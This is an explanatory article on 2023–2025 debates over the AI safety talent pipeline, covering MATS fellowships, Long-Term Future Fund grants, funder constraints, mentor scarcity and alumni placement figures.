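# Debates over the AI safety talent pipeline, 2023 to 2025

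## What is the AI safety talent pipeline, and why did people begin to argue about it?

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. In the early 2020s it was a small field with no dedicated degree, and its members built a sequence of courses, fellowships, grants and first jobs to bring in newcomers, which they call the talent pipeline. From 2023 to 2025, the people who ran the pipeline, funded it and hired from it argued over whether it was producing the right people and whether the field could use them. Almost all of them had a stake in the answer, and most of their figures came from the programs or their funders.

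### The route into the field

Around 2023, newcomers usually began with an introductory course, most often AGI Safety Fundamentals, a part-time program of readings and group discussion. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most tasks.) The course's organiser, later renamed BlueDot Impact, has trained more than 6,000 people since 2022, according to EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis*, a wiki that compiles such numbers second-hand. Those who wanted to do technical work might then attend a bootcamp such as ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, which runs for four to five weeks in London two or three times a year. The next step was a mentored fellowship, of which MATS was the best known. After that, people looked for a job at a safety organisation or a frontier lab (a company that builds the most capable AI models), started a PhD, or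 did independent research on a grant.

In *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, Ryan Kidd (2023), one of the leaders of MATS, noted that bootcamps need machine learning tutors, who are plentiful, while fellowships need working safety researchers with time to supervise, who are scarce. The memo also explains why he wanted the field to grow. AGI might arrive soon, he argued, so existing teams might not have time to work through the problem one step after another. He wanted the field to pursue many lines of research at once, chosen so that they would not all fail for the same reason. The obstacle, in his view, was a shortage of "research leads", people able to take charge of a theory of what could go wrong and a plan for preventing it. He supported MATS because he thought a good mentor and a group of peers were the quickest way to produce more of them. Kidd also thought that existing organisations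 should stay small, because growing beyond what their research managers could handle would blur their purpose.

### How MATS worked and grew

MATS, formerly SERI MATS, pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors for about ten to twelve weeks. Kidd reported in a May 2023 post for MATS, *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns*, that the typical fellow (MATS called them "scholars" in these years) was already a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and that only a tenth were undergraduates. Applicants had to already know the material from the introductory course, and mentors picked their own fellows.

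The fellows under one mentor generally shared an office. A month into the in-person phase, each fellow submitted a research plan that named the threat the project addressed, explained how the work would help, and set outputs and deadlines. From the winter of 2022–23, MATS also employed support staff who met fellows one to one. These staff did not evaluate fellows, so fellows could tell them about difficulties they would rather hide from a mentor. Kidd wrote that MATS offered a four-month extension because two months was sometimes too short to tell who was promising. By 2025 the extension lasted six months, and MATS accepted three quarters of a cohort into it.

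The pilot round had five fellows, including Kidd. In June 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a donor-supported fund that makes mostly small grants, gave $316,000 towards an eight-week round with seven mentors. By mid-2024 MATS had supported 213 fellows and 47 mentors, and was preparing for two cohorts of 90 a year. Around the start of 2026, Nathan Labenz, whose podcast MATS sponsors, put the number of alumni at 446 in Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. Applications grew faster than places, so the acceptance rate fell from 33% in the summer of 2022, the first round open to all, to 4.3% in the summer of 2025, according to figures Kidd gave in the discussion of his essay *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025).

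### Who paid

Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety in the period, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. It gave MATS $23.6 million, by EA Crux Project's count, and supplied about 45% of the LTFF's funding in 2022. The LTFF mattered more for whom it funded than for its size, since many of its grants went to individuals without an employer.

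From January 2022 to April 2023 the LTFF made 327 grants worth $12.16 million, an average of about $37,000 each. It accepted half of the applications that passed an initial screening. Some of the money went to work outside AI safety, including work on pandemics and a forecasting website, and when a donor asked for a breakdown by cause, the fund's managers didn't have one. Applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023, while the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 removed a large donor from the field. At the end of 2022 the managers raised their bar for funding so that they would have refused 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year. By July 2023 they had under $1 million in reserve, roughly a month's spending, and had put on hold the weakest 40% of the grants that still cleared the bar.

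Some of the money went to upskilling grants, which let people study or practise full time before they had a job in the field. In January 2022, the fund gave one anonymous applicant $3,000 to acquire a background in technical AI and gave Paul Colognese $13,000 for an educational scholarship in AI safety. It published only one line about each, but its managers explained their reasoning for some larger grants to people at a similar stage. Joseph Bloom, who had finished among the top three participants at ARENA, received $50,000 to study the inner workings of a type of AI model called a decision transformer. Thomas Larsen, who evaluated the application, thought people were generally more productive in an organisation than alone, and urged Bloom to apply for jobs. But the jobs were so competitive that Bloom would probably not get one, and in that case Larsen thought it was better to fund his independent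 research than to lose it.

The fund usually offered new grantees about 70% of what they could earn in industry. Oliver Habryka, another of its managers, said this was a compromise, because if the fund paid much less it would lose talented people to companies, and if it paid more it would attract applicants who liked the idea of a salary with little supervision.

Zhang, Parikh and colleagues described one such decision in more detail in their report on the fund's grants from May 2023 to March 2024. Gabriel Mukobi received $40,680 towards a master's degree in computer science at Stanford. Some managers doubted the research he proposed, and some doubted the value of funding master's degrees at all, but they treated the grant as an investment in skills and set the research doubts aside. They compared him with the marginal MATS graduate. They judged him better than the median graduate at finding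 a direction unaided, and thought a university offered more social support than independent research, though probably less mentoring relevant to alignment. Mukobi went on to produce several publications, was admitted to four of the six PhD programs he applied to, and finished early enough to leave part of the grant unspent. This good result is weak evidence about typical grants, because the fund had selected this one to show donors.

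In 2023, a reader asked what fraction of people with upskilling grants were doing useful work in AI safety several years later. A fund manager answered that nothing was public, but that light internal checks suggested the grants were often "pretty useful" for speeding people up. The fund hoped to have figures to share within a few months. The manager added that there was little long-run evidence because the fund had been making such grants for only a year or two. Readers pointed out that it had given one of $10,000 to Orpheus Lummis in early 2019, and the manager conceded that only the large numbers of grants were recent. Another manager said the fund was trying to bring in outside evaluators to reduce bias, probably from within the same community. Zhang and colleagues' 2024 list of the fund's recent writings includes no such evaluation, and it seems that none ever appeared.

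The closest thing to one is an older review that covers grants of every kind, Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021). Sempere graded 23 grants worth $803,650 after a brief online search for each.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
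| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants met or beat expectations, which is 48% of the grants and 41% of the money. Sempere himself described a success rate of 30 to 40% as disappointing, but wondered whether it was about right for a fund that takes risks on purpose. More than a third of the money (the bottom row) went to people about whom he could find almost nothing. He followed up on some of these grants, and it seemed that some of the people had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. He left out five further grants because of conflicts of interest. He also observed that grantees did clearly better when they had already done the thing they applied to do, which matters for upskilling grants because they are designed for people who have not.

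### The argument over "mass movement building"

Before MATS was large, some people already had doubts about growing the field. Kidd recalled in 2025 that "an influential memo from 2022" had warned against mass movement building because it would lower the field's average quality. He did not give the memo's author or title, and it does not appear to be public.

In October 2022 Habryka wrote a long list of his worries. Besides his work for the LTFF, he ran Lightcone, the organisation behind the discussion forum LessWrong and a Berkeley office where MATS fellows worked. Lightcone published the list early in 2023 to explain why it was closing the office. Habryka wrote that talk of AI risk seemed mainly to have made people excited about building AGI, and that people worried about the risk had been responsible for a substantial share of the progress towards it. He feared that much of the effort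 to build up the field was doing net harm, though he allowed that some of his worry might be ordinary alienation at watching his social world turn professional. His colleague Ben Pace complained, more practically, that MATS brought in too many people for two and a half months, when a four-day workshop could have picked out a smaller number who deserved the investment. Nothing connects Habryka's list with the memo Kidd remembered, but the list shows how seriously people near the center of the pipeline took the idea that the pipeline might be harmful.

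Kidd's post of May 2023 answered three criticisms, all of which he called real and important. One was that the programs were producing more aspiring researchers than there were jobs. A commenter on *AGI safety field building projects I'd like to see*, who had found a full-time job, described many others as stuck at the junior level after several programs. Kidd replied that alumni were also creating jobs, and that three had started teams or organisations that were hiring: a group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Leap Labs and Apollo Research. He expected more funders to arrive as interest in AI rose. He also counted alumni who returned to academia or industry as successes if they did more relevant work there or gained skills for a later job in alignment. The new teams did answer the criticism, though only on a small scale. His expectation of new funders was less convincing,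 because within two months the LTFF, which had provided $195,000 to start Leap Labs, was holding back grants for lack of money.

Habryka was most troubled by the criticism that training programs feed capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful without making them safer. Kidd's main reply was that most MATS fellows were already studying machine learning or a related subject and would have ended up in AI without the program. He added that MATS advertised mainly within the AI safety community and paid much less than an industry internship, so it was a poor choice for anyone who only wanted a career in AI. He also estimated that one more median MATS fellow working on safety was worth five to ten more median capabilities researchers.

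Even at the lower rate, a cohort would do net harm only if more than five in six of its fellows moved to capabilities work. Kidd thought it very unlikely that even one to five people per cohort would do so, and he later estimated that about 2% of alumni did capabilities work at frontier labs. The rate itself was a judgment, which he supported by saying that most capabilities researchers work on things of little consequence and that safety has more easy gains left. But mentors select fellows for technical skill, so those who leave may be better than the median capabilities researcher.

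The deeper disagreement was over whether to judge the pipeline by the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers or by its effect on the time left before AGI. A forum commenter defended Kidd's reasoning with invented numbers: if a field of 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers gains 500 of each, the ratio improves from 10 to 1 to 7 to 1. Habryka thought that more time before AGI improves humanity's chances. On that view, the 500 extra capabilities researchers do harm that the 500 in safety must offset before there is any net benefit. A former MIRI recruiter, commenting on Kidd's 2025 essay, gave a real example. The clearest effect they could recall having on any workshop participant was to interest someone in AI safety who, a few months later, left a job outside machine learning to do capabilities work at OpenAI.

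The remaining criticism was that a rush of newcomers who were naive or deferred too readily to their mentors would lower the quality of thinking in the field. In response, Kidd pointed to how MATS was run. Fellows wrote their own research plans, could change mentors, heard speakers who disagreed with one another, and lived and studied alongside people from other groups. MATS told them to "download but don't defer" to a mentor's picture of the problem. These are sensible precautions against deference, but they do not show whether the fellows thought well or what happens when a field takes in many people at once.

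By 2025 Kidd was less sympathetic to this worry. He wrote that he did not really understand it, since later programs and grantmakers could keep their standards high. Habryka answered that people who want to get in will learn to imitate whatever the selectors look for. He thought this had already happened, and that the median MATS fellow had become worse over several cohorts and half the fellows could not explain why AI might threaten human existence. Kidd denied this, saying that mentors' ratings, job placements and scores on a coding test had all gone up. This did not persuade Habryka, who was talking about judgment, while these measures mostly reflected technical skill. He also said he would expect a falling acceptance rate if more people were gaming the process. Someone who had been a fellow in both the fourth and eighth cohorts partly agreed with each of them. In their view, the later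 cohort had fewer people who stood out and some who had hardly thought about the risk, though most were very concerned about it, but the earlier one had more people who were plainly incompetent.

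## Were there too many junior researchers, or too few mentors and jobs?

In May 2023 Kidd argued that MATS alumni were creating jobs as well as looking for them. Four months later one of those alumni, Marius Hobbhahn, argued that the field needed many more people to do the same. He had recently started Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. In *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), he wrote that existing organisations were turning away able people and could not grow fast enough to take them in. He admitted that, as a founder, he was "certainly biased".

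### Hobbhahn's guess

Hobbhahn guessed that there were between 2 and 20 times as many suitable people as places for them. The lower figure covered people who could do meaningful work within a month of starting a job. The upper figure also included those who would need up to six months and decent mentoring.

He acknowledged that he had no solid method, and he kept the underlying numbers private. Apollo was hiring at the time, and he thought its applicants alone could have staffed a handful of new organisations. He knew of people who he thought were good enough but who had been rejected by MATS, the frontier labs or Redwood Research's training programs. He had seen fellows struggle to find full-time work after MATS, and engineers who wanted to leave other machine learning jobs for AI safety but had no job to move to. Employers also told him about good applicants they had turned down for lack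 of money or mentors.

One person can apply to MATS, Redwood and three labs in the same year, so counting rejections makes the surplus look larger than it is. The upper figure also depends on decent mentoring, which many people thought the field lacked. If nobody could mentor the extra people, the guess would fall towards its lower end. A commenter asked why salaries were so high if the pool was so large. Competition from other employers may explain the salaries, since Hobbhahn thought many of the applicants could get jobs at companies like Google and Meta.

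Other people's experiences fitted his account. One commenter had led a team and carried out hundreds of model training runs in a previous job, then spent a year and a half on independent alignment research while several safety organisations turned them down. The comment led to a job. Another commenter said that people on a BlueDot course had applied for roles that each drew more than 100 other applicants, and sometimes more than 500.

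Hobbhahn's benchmark was for at least half of all MATS fellows to find jobs immediately after the program, and he thought the field was not even close. Unlike the guess, the benchmark could be checked, but the result would depend on how many fellows want a job right away rather than a return to their studies.

### Would failure be cheap?

Hobbhahn accepted that more than half of the new organisations might fail, but thought this would do little harm. Most of their staff would otherwise have done no AI safety work, and some might have joined capabilities teams. If an organisation closed, its staff could take what they had learned to another one. He suggested that funders offer a "starter package" of $250,000 to $500,000 for five people to work together for six months. He did not think most such groups would speed up AI much, because an organisation with less than about $50 million probably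 could not train a model near the frontier.

This argument works better for junior staff than for founders, who usually have other options. In the discussion of Hobbhahn's post, Ben West guessed that most people who could found an organisation could also be middle or senior managers in an existing one, and would do more good there. Hobbhahn replied that existing organisations were hiring too slowly for a manager to build a team as quickly as a founder could, and that someone with a new research plan might not find an existing organisation willing to take it on. West was unconvinced because companies tend to grow by a similar percentage whatever their size, so the large ones usually add more people.

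Each of them was right about a different period. In the same discussion, Thomas Kwa wrote that the Center for AI Safety had stopped hiring because it lacked money, and that FAR AI, a research nonprofit, would hire only one research engineer in the next few months. Kidd told Cognitive Revolution that by early 2026 FAR AI was doubling in size every year and Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling.

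### Agendas and exceptional people

Some people thought there were few organisations because there were few good research agendas and few people able to lead one. This was close to Kidd's view that the field lacked research leads. Hobbhahn agreed this was technically true, but thought people could learn to lead by doing it. He said he knew many people without leadership experience who could run an agenda for a group of three to ten. A new group could spend its first year repeating other people's experiments, extending them or taking on projects that established organisations wanted to hand over.

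He gave two examples of fairly junior researchers whose ideas he would fund with $500,000 or more for a year. Jesse Hoogland was applying a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to neural networks, and Kaarel Hänni was working on ways to detect what a model internally treats as true. Both soon had organisations to support their work. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that Hoogland's, Timaeus, had about 8 staff by 2025 and Hänni's, Cadenza Labs, about 3. So Hobbhahn was right that junior people could build something that lasted, but the two organisations together employed only about 11 people. Groups that survived are also easier to find than groups that did not. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the field's published writing on hiring, found no solid data on how many organisations start each year or how many last.

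Another objection was that a few exceptional people do most of the good, and that they already get jobs. Hobbhahn answered that nobody can reliably identify these people in advance, and that they get more done with a team around them. He also argued that a few people would matter most in a field of 10,000 just as they do in a field of 500, so the pattern is no reason to stop growing at the present size. That is correct, but good supervisors have limited time, and hiring a newcomer is a loss once that person is likely to contribute less than the supervisor could have done alone in the same hours.

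Hobbhahn thought the field was too small in any case. He put it at 100 to 500 full-time people, against 130,000 for the Manhattan Project and 400,000 for the Apollo program, and wanted it to grow tenfold every two years. These comparisons favor his argument, because both totals include many construction and factory workers. The growth analysis included smaller comparisons of a few thousand people, such as the Human Genome Project, which had about 3,000 researchers.

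### Why funders did not rush in

Hobbhahn was puzzled that people around him found money scarce while large funders told him that AI safety was their top priority and that they wanted to spend more. Ajeya Cotra, a senior program officer at Open Philanthropy, explained in a reply to his post how both could be true. She was the only person there who worked mainly on funding technical safety research. She had begun making grants in November 2022 and spent her first months on applicants who had lost money in the collapse of FTX. She had no team yet and had not invited open applications because she could not have kept up with them.

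Cotra also said that Open Philanthropy set a higher bar for someone starting an organisation than for the same person seeking a career grant or PhD funding. In its experience, new organisations often brought complications that those grants did not, particularly when the founders were young and inexperienced. She was very uncertain whether this was the right policy, and nobody senior had had time to develop a better one. Her reply weakens the claim that failed organisations would use few resources, because every new organisation takes up a grantmaker's time whether or not it succeeds.

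The LTFF was no more likely to help new organisations. Linch Zhang, one of its managers, had replied a few days earlier that its biggest constraints were money and strategic vision. He expected that even if the fund raised twice as much, it would support its existing grantees and more independent researchers before most new organisations. Hobbhahn regarded independent research as a poor substitute for a job. He thought few people with families or established careers would take the risk and that many researchers worked better in a team.

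Open Philanthropy later hired more grantmakers. In 2026, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reported that the technical safety team at Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's new name, had tripled in a year. The review also cited Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker there, who estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world made grants for AI safety and said they still passed over promising projects for lack of time.

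People who were not funders still disagreed about the cause. *Stop Applying And Get To Work* (2025) advised rejected applicants to find something useful to do without waiting for a job. In the comments, one person wrote that there was not enough money to create the jobs. Another suspected that senior mentors were scarcer, and a third thought there was plenty of money but too few people to vet and mentor newcomers.

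### How the shortage of supervisors sustains itself

The clearest case that mentors are the real constraint comes from interviews that John Teichman of MATS held in late 2025 with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They told him that a senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops, even when there is money to hire more. Each junior employee therefore takes up some of an organisation's scarcest resource, its senior researchers' time, and a bad hire wastes it. So organisations hire people who need little supervision, and they want proof of this from someone who has worked with the candidate or from a colleague they trust. Most juniors cannot offer that proof, and without a job they have few chances to gain the experience that would make them senior, so the number of supervisors does not grow.

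In an earlier comment, Kidd wrote that producing a researcher takes a long time and often requires an apprenticeship, because mentors pass on things that are hard to put into words. MATS was designed to provide some of that apprenticeship, but the people Teichman interviewed thought three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. For 2026, Kidd planned to add a residency of one to two years.

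AI may be making it harder for juniors to find work. Teichman's interviewees said that experienced engineers notice when AI-generated code is poorly designed, while junior engineers often accept it and build things that someone has to rewrite. They expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years. Job advertisements already favored experience by June 2026. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) recorded 69 open roles at eight AI safety organisations, of which only 6% were open to people early in their careers and 46% had an explicitly senior title. This was a small sample from a single day, and some of the senior roles were in management rather than research.

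Teichman called his findings a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. They also suit MATS, which offers the mentoring and references that employers said they wanted. Some of the evidence supports a different conclusion. A few larger organisations told him that they had room for more staff but that internal headcount limits stopped them from hiring, so what they lacked was approved jobs.

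The interviews help explain why Hobbhahn saw so many good candidates while employers said they could not find any. Kidd told Cognitive Revolution that hiring managers had money and a clear need, but that applicants were "not at our bar". He said that a fast-growing team had to consider whether a new person was good enough to justify the extra management. By his account, some managers at OpenAI had 10 to 20 people under them, and one at Anthropic had 18. Someone who would do well with an hour of guidance a day is a good candidate only if the employer has that hour to give. Hobbhahn counted such people as able in his upper figure, but the employers did not.

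Hobbhahn answered that every senior person started as a junior. On that view, the shortage should ease as today's juniors gain experience and begin to supervise others. But the number who become senior depends on how many people the current mentors can train. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 mentors each train two people a year and that one in ten of those trainees later becomes a mentor. The field would then gain 20 mentors a year whether 500 or 5,000 people applied.

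A larger pool still helps a little, because mentors can choose people who need less of their time. People can also learn elsewhere. Kidd said fellows who came to MATS with research experience did much better on average, and he advised many people to stay in academia and finish a PhD. Hobbhahn's quicker remedy was to let fairly junior people mentor straight away. He thought many of them would be good at it, particularly those who had managed people in other fields.

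### Why MATS turned mentors away

MATS rejected most of the people who offered to mentor for winter 2026, which is odd if mentors were so scarce. It accepted 27% of them, Kidd wrote in the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders*, whereas it had accepted every would-be mentor in summer 2022.

Part of the explanation is that MATS and employers need different things. Many MATS mentors already work at places like Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Redwood, and guide a few fellows for a few months alongside their jobs. MATS doesn't give an employer another supervisor by turning a mentor down, or create a permanent job by accepting one.

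The rest has to do with how MATS chooses mentors. Applicants describe their research, their mentoring experience and the projects they would supervise, and outside experts review them. MATS once used 12 advisers, and by 2026 Kidd put the committee at between 20 and 40 researchers, strategists and heads of organisations. They judge the value of the research as well as the person's ability to teach, and they have tended to rate governance researchers low. MATS also chooses some mentors itself to keep the research varied. One critic of Kidd's essay complained that the program had dropped nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems and replaced them with people doing easier, less useful work. So at least part of the shortage is of mentors whose research the committee thinks is worth supporting.

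Hobbhahn would probably have let more of the rejected mentors try. The merits of that depend on how much fellows learn from mentors the committee rates lower, and nobody has published a comparison. Other fellowships, like MATS, preferred quality to numbers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reported that many fellowships left places unfilled, although many of them accepted less than 3% of applicants. Either their standards were too high, or there were fewer suitable people than Hobbhahn believed.

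In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd instead concluded from the growth in offers that training programs and founders were the main constraints. He wrote that applications from mentors were growing by a factor of 1.5 a year, and those from fellows even faster, while the number of researchers working in the field was growing by a factor of only 1.25. At those rates, the ratio of mentor applications to working researchers rises by 20% a year (1.5 / 1.25 = 1.2) and roughly doubles in four years.

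This does not mean that the field will have twice as many good mentors for its size. MATS became much better known over these years, so a growing share of working researchers may have thought of applying. The 1.25 figure is more reliable. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis* estimated that technical staff had grown by 21% a year, to about 600 in 2025. Its author assumed that each organisation had always been its present size, which exaggerates the early numbers and makes growth look slower than it was. But the two figures are not fully independent, because Kidd supplied some of the data.

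Both growth rates are far below what Kidd and Hobbhahn wanted. Kidd hoped to make the field 10 to 100 times larger in eight years, but at 25% growth a year it would become about 6 times larger. Hobbhahn wanted a tenfold increase every two years, which would take about ten years at that rate.

### The number of fellows in 2026

Meanwhile, the training programs kept growing. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for the summer of 2026, according to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the program's data, and MATS had planned for 120 fellows. In April 2026 Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that run programs for people entering AI safety, estimated that about 20 research fellowships would train 2,000 to 2,500 fellows that year. The estimate appears to include fellows in policy research, although later writers have quoted it as a count of technical fellows.

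The growth analysis put the field at about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, with 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, advocacy and other work. If the technical staff grows by 21% a year and the rest by about 30%, the field adds roughly 280 posts a year, or one for every seven to nine fellows. One commenter suspected that the analysis had missed up to half of the technical researchers. If it missed half, the field would add about 400 posts a year, or one for every five or six fellows.

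Competition is probably less severe than this. Many people attend several fellowships in turn, so the total counts some of them more than once. Others go back to a degree, and people who leave the field free up jobs that the growth figures don't include. Kairos and Constellation also had a reason to stress the number of researchers coming through, because they published the estimate to announce a new program for non-researchers.

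## Where did alumni end up, and what do the figures show?

If jobs were as scarce as Hobbhahn thought, many fellows should have struggled to find one. The most detailed evidence comes from a 2024 survey in which MATS asked alumni of its first four cohorts (winter 2021–22 to summer 2023) about their careers. Seventy-two people responded, or 46% of those alumni.

### The 2024 survey

Of the 72 respondents, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment (giving an AI the aims its makers intend) or control (limiting the damage an AI can do if alignment fails). Another 29% were doing alignment research independently, and 1.4% were working on capabilities. MATS combined the first two groups and reported that 78% were doing alignment work.

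Most alumni did not answer, so the true share could be far from 78%. If the 72 respondents were 46% of alumni, there were about 157 alumni, and 85 of them did not reply. About 56 respondents were in the field, so the share for all alumni was between 36% (56 / 157, if none of the other 85 were in the field) and 90% (141 / 157, if all of them were). The same method gives limits for the narrower categories.

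| Current work | Share of respondents | Lowest possible share of all alumni | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job or internship in alignment or control | 49% | 22% | 76% |
| The same, plus independent alignment research | 78% | 36% | 90% |
| Capabilities | 1.4% | 0.6% | 55% |

Neither extreme is plausible, but the true share was probably below 78%, because people who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it. When MATS surveyed its alumni again in 2025, its analysts warned that mostly engaged and successful alumni had chosen to answer. If the 85 alumni who did not reply in 2024 were half as likely to be in the field as those who did, the overall share was about 57%.

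The 21 people doing independent research are harder to classify, because the label covers both someone with a grant and a plan and someone doing research while applying unsuccessfully for jobs. One respondent had about ten projects they wanted to pursue alone. Another had applied for years to any safety job that suited their circumstances, found short-term grants too stressful, and had begun to doubt that they could make a difference. The survey category did not separate paid work from unpaid, or full-time work from part-time.

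The answers about job applications are better evidence about employment. Of the respondents, 54% had applied for a job since MATS and got past the first round of interviews, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer. At most about 25 people, or a third of the respondents, had therefore accepted a job, and some of the jobs may have been outside AI safety. Hobbhahn wanted at least half of fellows to find jobs right after the program. Comparing the survey result with his target is a little unfair to MATS, since some of the respondents who hadn't accepted offers had gone back to a degree or started an organisation.

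### The correction to the capabilities figure

MATS first reported that 7% of respondents, or five people, worked on capabilities, but later corrected this to one person. Two of the five had not finished the program before the winter of 2023–24, so they fell outside the survey. Two more first answered in September 2024, after MATS had gathered the data for its statistics. MATS calculated that including those two would give 3 out of 74, or 4.1%, but thought this figure would be misleading because several other alumni had also answered late.

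The correction was reasonable, but the category was loose. One of the three remaining people worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a large body of text. Another did both alignment and pretraining there. The third was at a start-up incubator, working on companies meant to improve AI safety, which few people would call capabilities work. Alumni on the labs' safety teams generally put themselves under alignment, so the survey could not show how many had gone to work at a lab. MATS said it was looking up each person's employer separately.

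### Five months after the spring 2024 extension

A smaller follow-up makes the job market look worse. From April to July 2024, 36 fellows continued their research in the MATS extension. About five months after the extension ended, MATS surveyed and interviewed 18 of them. Of those 18, 61% were working full time on AI safety, 22% were doing some safety-related work, and 17%, or three people, had no job.

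Of the 18 alumni, one (6%) worked at a technical safety organisation, six were doing independent research, and four were in PhD programs. Elsewhere in the report, MATS said about 17%, or three people, were at "established orgs", perhaps because it counted other kinds of employer. By either count, few had the kind of job most of them wanted.

Most of these fellows had hoped to join a frontier lab. MATS found no clear case of any who succeeded, although one got a non-safety technical job at a lab. Fellows worried that the top labs asked for three to five years of engineering experience. MATS blamed the unemployment partly on a shortage of positions and partly on fellows having no backup plan or technical skills that were too weak.

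These results are surprising because the extension was selective, so its fellows should have done better than the average fellow. They needed a mentor's endorsement, a research plan that reviewers approved, and their own funding, usually from the LTFF or Open Philanthropy. But five months is a short time to find a job, and with 18 people, one person's answer changes the result by almost six percentage points. The follow-up also came before the fast growth in safety teams that Kidd described in early 2026.

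### Two estimates of 80%

For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay compiled 647 profiles from nine fellowships that he thought could lead directly to a job. About a third were from MATS. He found that 11.1% of the people had done another fellowship afterwards. The rate was 6.9% for MATS but 20.2% for ERA, a Cambridge fellowship that he had thought of as equally advanced. Clay considered this inefficient. A commenter disagreed, saying that some people may need six months to change careers where others need three.

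If Clay's rate is typical, excluding people who had already done a fellowship would lower the estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 fellows for 2026 by only about a tenth. The true rate may be higher, because Clay's data came from LinkedIn, where people are less likely to list minor fellowships.

He estimated that about 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety. When a surprised reader asked how he had defined this, he replied that he had no formal definition and "was eyeballing it a bit". He had extracted the data with AI tools and then relied on his own judgment. His method also biases the estimate upward, because someone who has moved to an unrelated career may not list a safety fellowship.

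In reply to another question, Clay estimated that 4.5% of the people, around 30, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. Not all of them were necessarily doing capabilities work, since labs also employ lawyers and policy staff. If both estimates are right, there were about 18 alumni in AI safety for each one in this group. To cancel out the good done by the alumni in safety, the average member of this group would have to do about 18 times as much harm as the average alumnus in safety did good. Kidd's exchange rate implies a much lower ratio. Habryka, however, doubted that all the safety jobs did good.

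MATS likewise reported, in a 2025 post recruiting for its ninth program, that 80% of alumni who had finished before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. It added that 10% had co-founded start-ups in the area that were still active. MATS did not explain how it had counted them. The 80% figure may come from the employer research it had promised a year earlier, which would be an improvement on a survey because it does not depend on people answering. But MATS did not say whether it had included independent researchers, and "security" makes the category broader than the alignment work in the 2024 survey. The 10% refers to people, so several of them may have founded the same company.

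Clay was encouraged that his estimate matched MATS's. The match is weak confirmation, because MATS alumni were a large part of his sample and he had no fixed rule for deciding who was in the field.

### What would alumni have done anyway?

A program can place 80% of its fellows and still make little difference if the same people would have found similar work without it. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Laura Thomas-Walters (2026) divided this problem into two questions: would the person have got the job without the program, and if not, would the employer have hired someone else just as good? A placement adds to the field only if the answer to both is no. Thomas-Walters is an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programs.

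The second question depends on whether the field had too many juniors, which was disputed. If Hobbhahn was right that there were at least twice as many suitable people as places, each placement added little, because an employer who lost one good candidate could usually hire another. If employers were right that hardly anyone met their standards, each placement added a lot. So a program cannot easily claim both that its graduates are in demand and that the field has many good people without jobs.

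Most of the evidence on the first question comes from alumni themselves. MATS asked its summer 2023 fellows what they might have done without the program and let them choose more than one answer. Independent research was chosen by 50%, studying on their own by 46%, and a job at a technology company by 41%. Many therefore expected to keep moving towards the field, but without a mentor.

In the 2024 survey, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. The combined figure doesn't show how many chose "possibly", which is a weaker claim. LessWrong posts counted as publications and were the most common kind. Ten percent said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months.

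Thomas-Walters was most struck that 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend. She argued that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered alignment research anyway, so MATS may be measuring how well it selects people rather than how much it helps them. That is possible, but alumni may instead have been willing to come unpaid because MATS provided a mentor, an office and housing that they could not get elsewhere. They also answered after they knew how the program had gone.

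In the 2024 survey, 72% of alumni said mentorship was the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same of their peers. This counts slightly against the view that mentors are what the field lacks most. But every fellow had both, so the ratings cannot show how much a group of peers would achieve without a mentor.

MATS seems to have made a very large difference for a few people, which a placement rate misses. Hobbhahn was already doing safety research on an LTFF grant before he joined, so he would probably count as "in the field" with or without MATS. A placement rate also gives him the same weight as a fellow who found a junior job. But *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, quotes him as saying that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". He said the program gave him time to develop a research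 agenda and introduced him to his first colleagues.

The same post reported a survey that Coefficient Giving ran in 2023. The funder asked 329 people who were doing, or seemed likely to do, important work on global catastrophic risks to list the four biggest influences on their careers. Sixty percent named a program or organisation that Coefficient Giving funded. University groups came first with 25%, and only 2% named MATS. The low figure for MATS means little, because the answers mostly reflected events from 2020 to 2022, when the program was small and new. The 60% may be too high, since the funder was asking about its own grants and had found some respondents through the organisations it was evaluating.

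A comparison with similar people who did not attend would be much better evidence than any of these figures. Thomas-Walters examined 17 talent programs and found that none had published such a comparison, not even a follow-up of rejected applicants. Only two had published the response rate for the survey behind their results.

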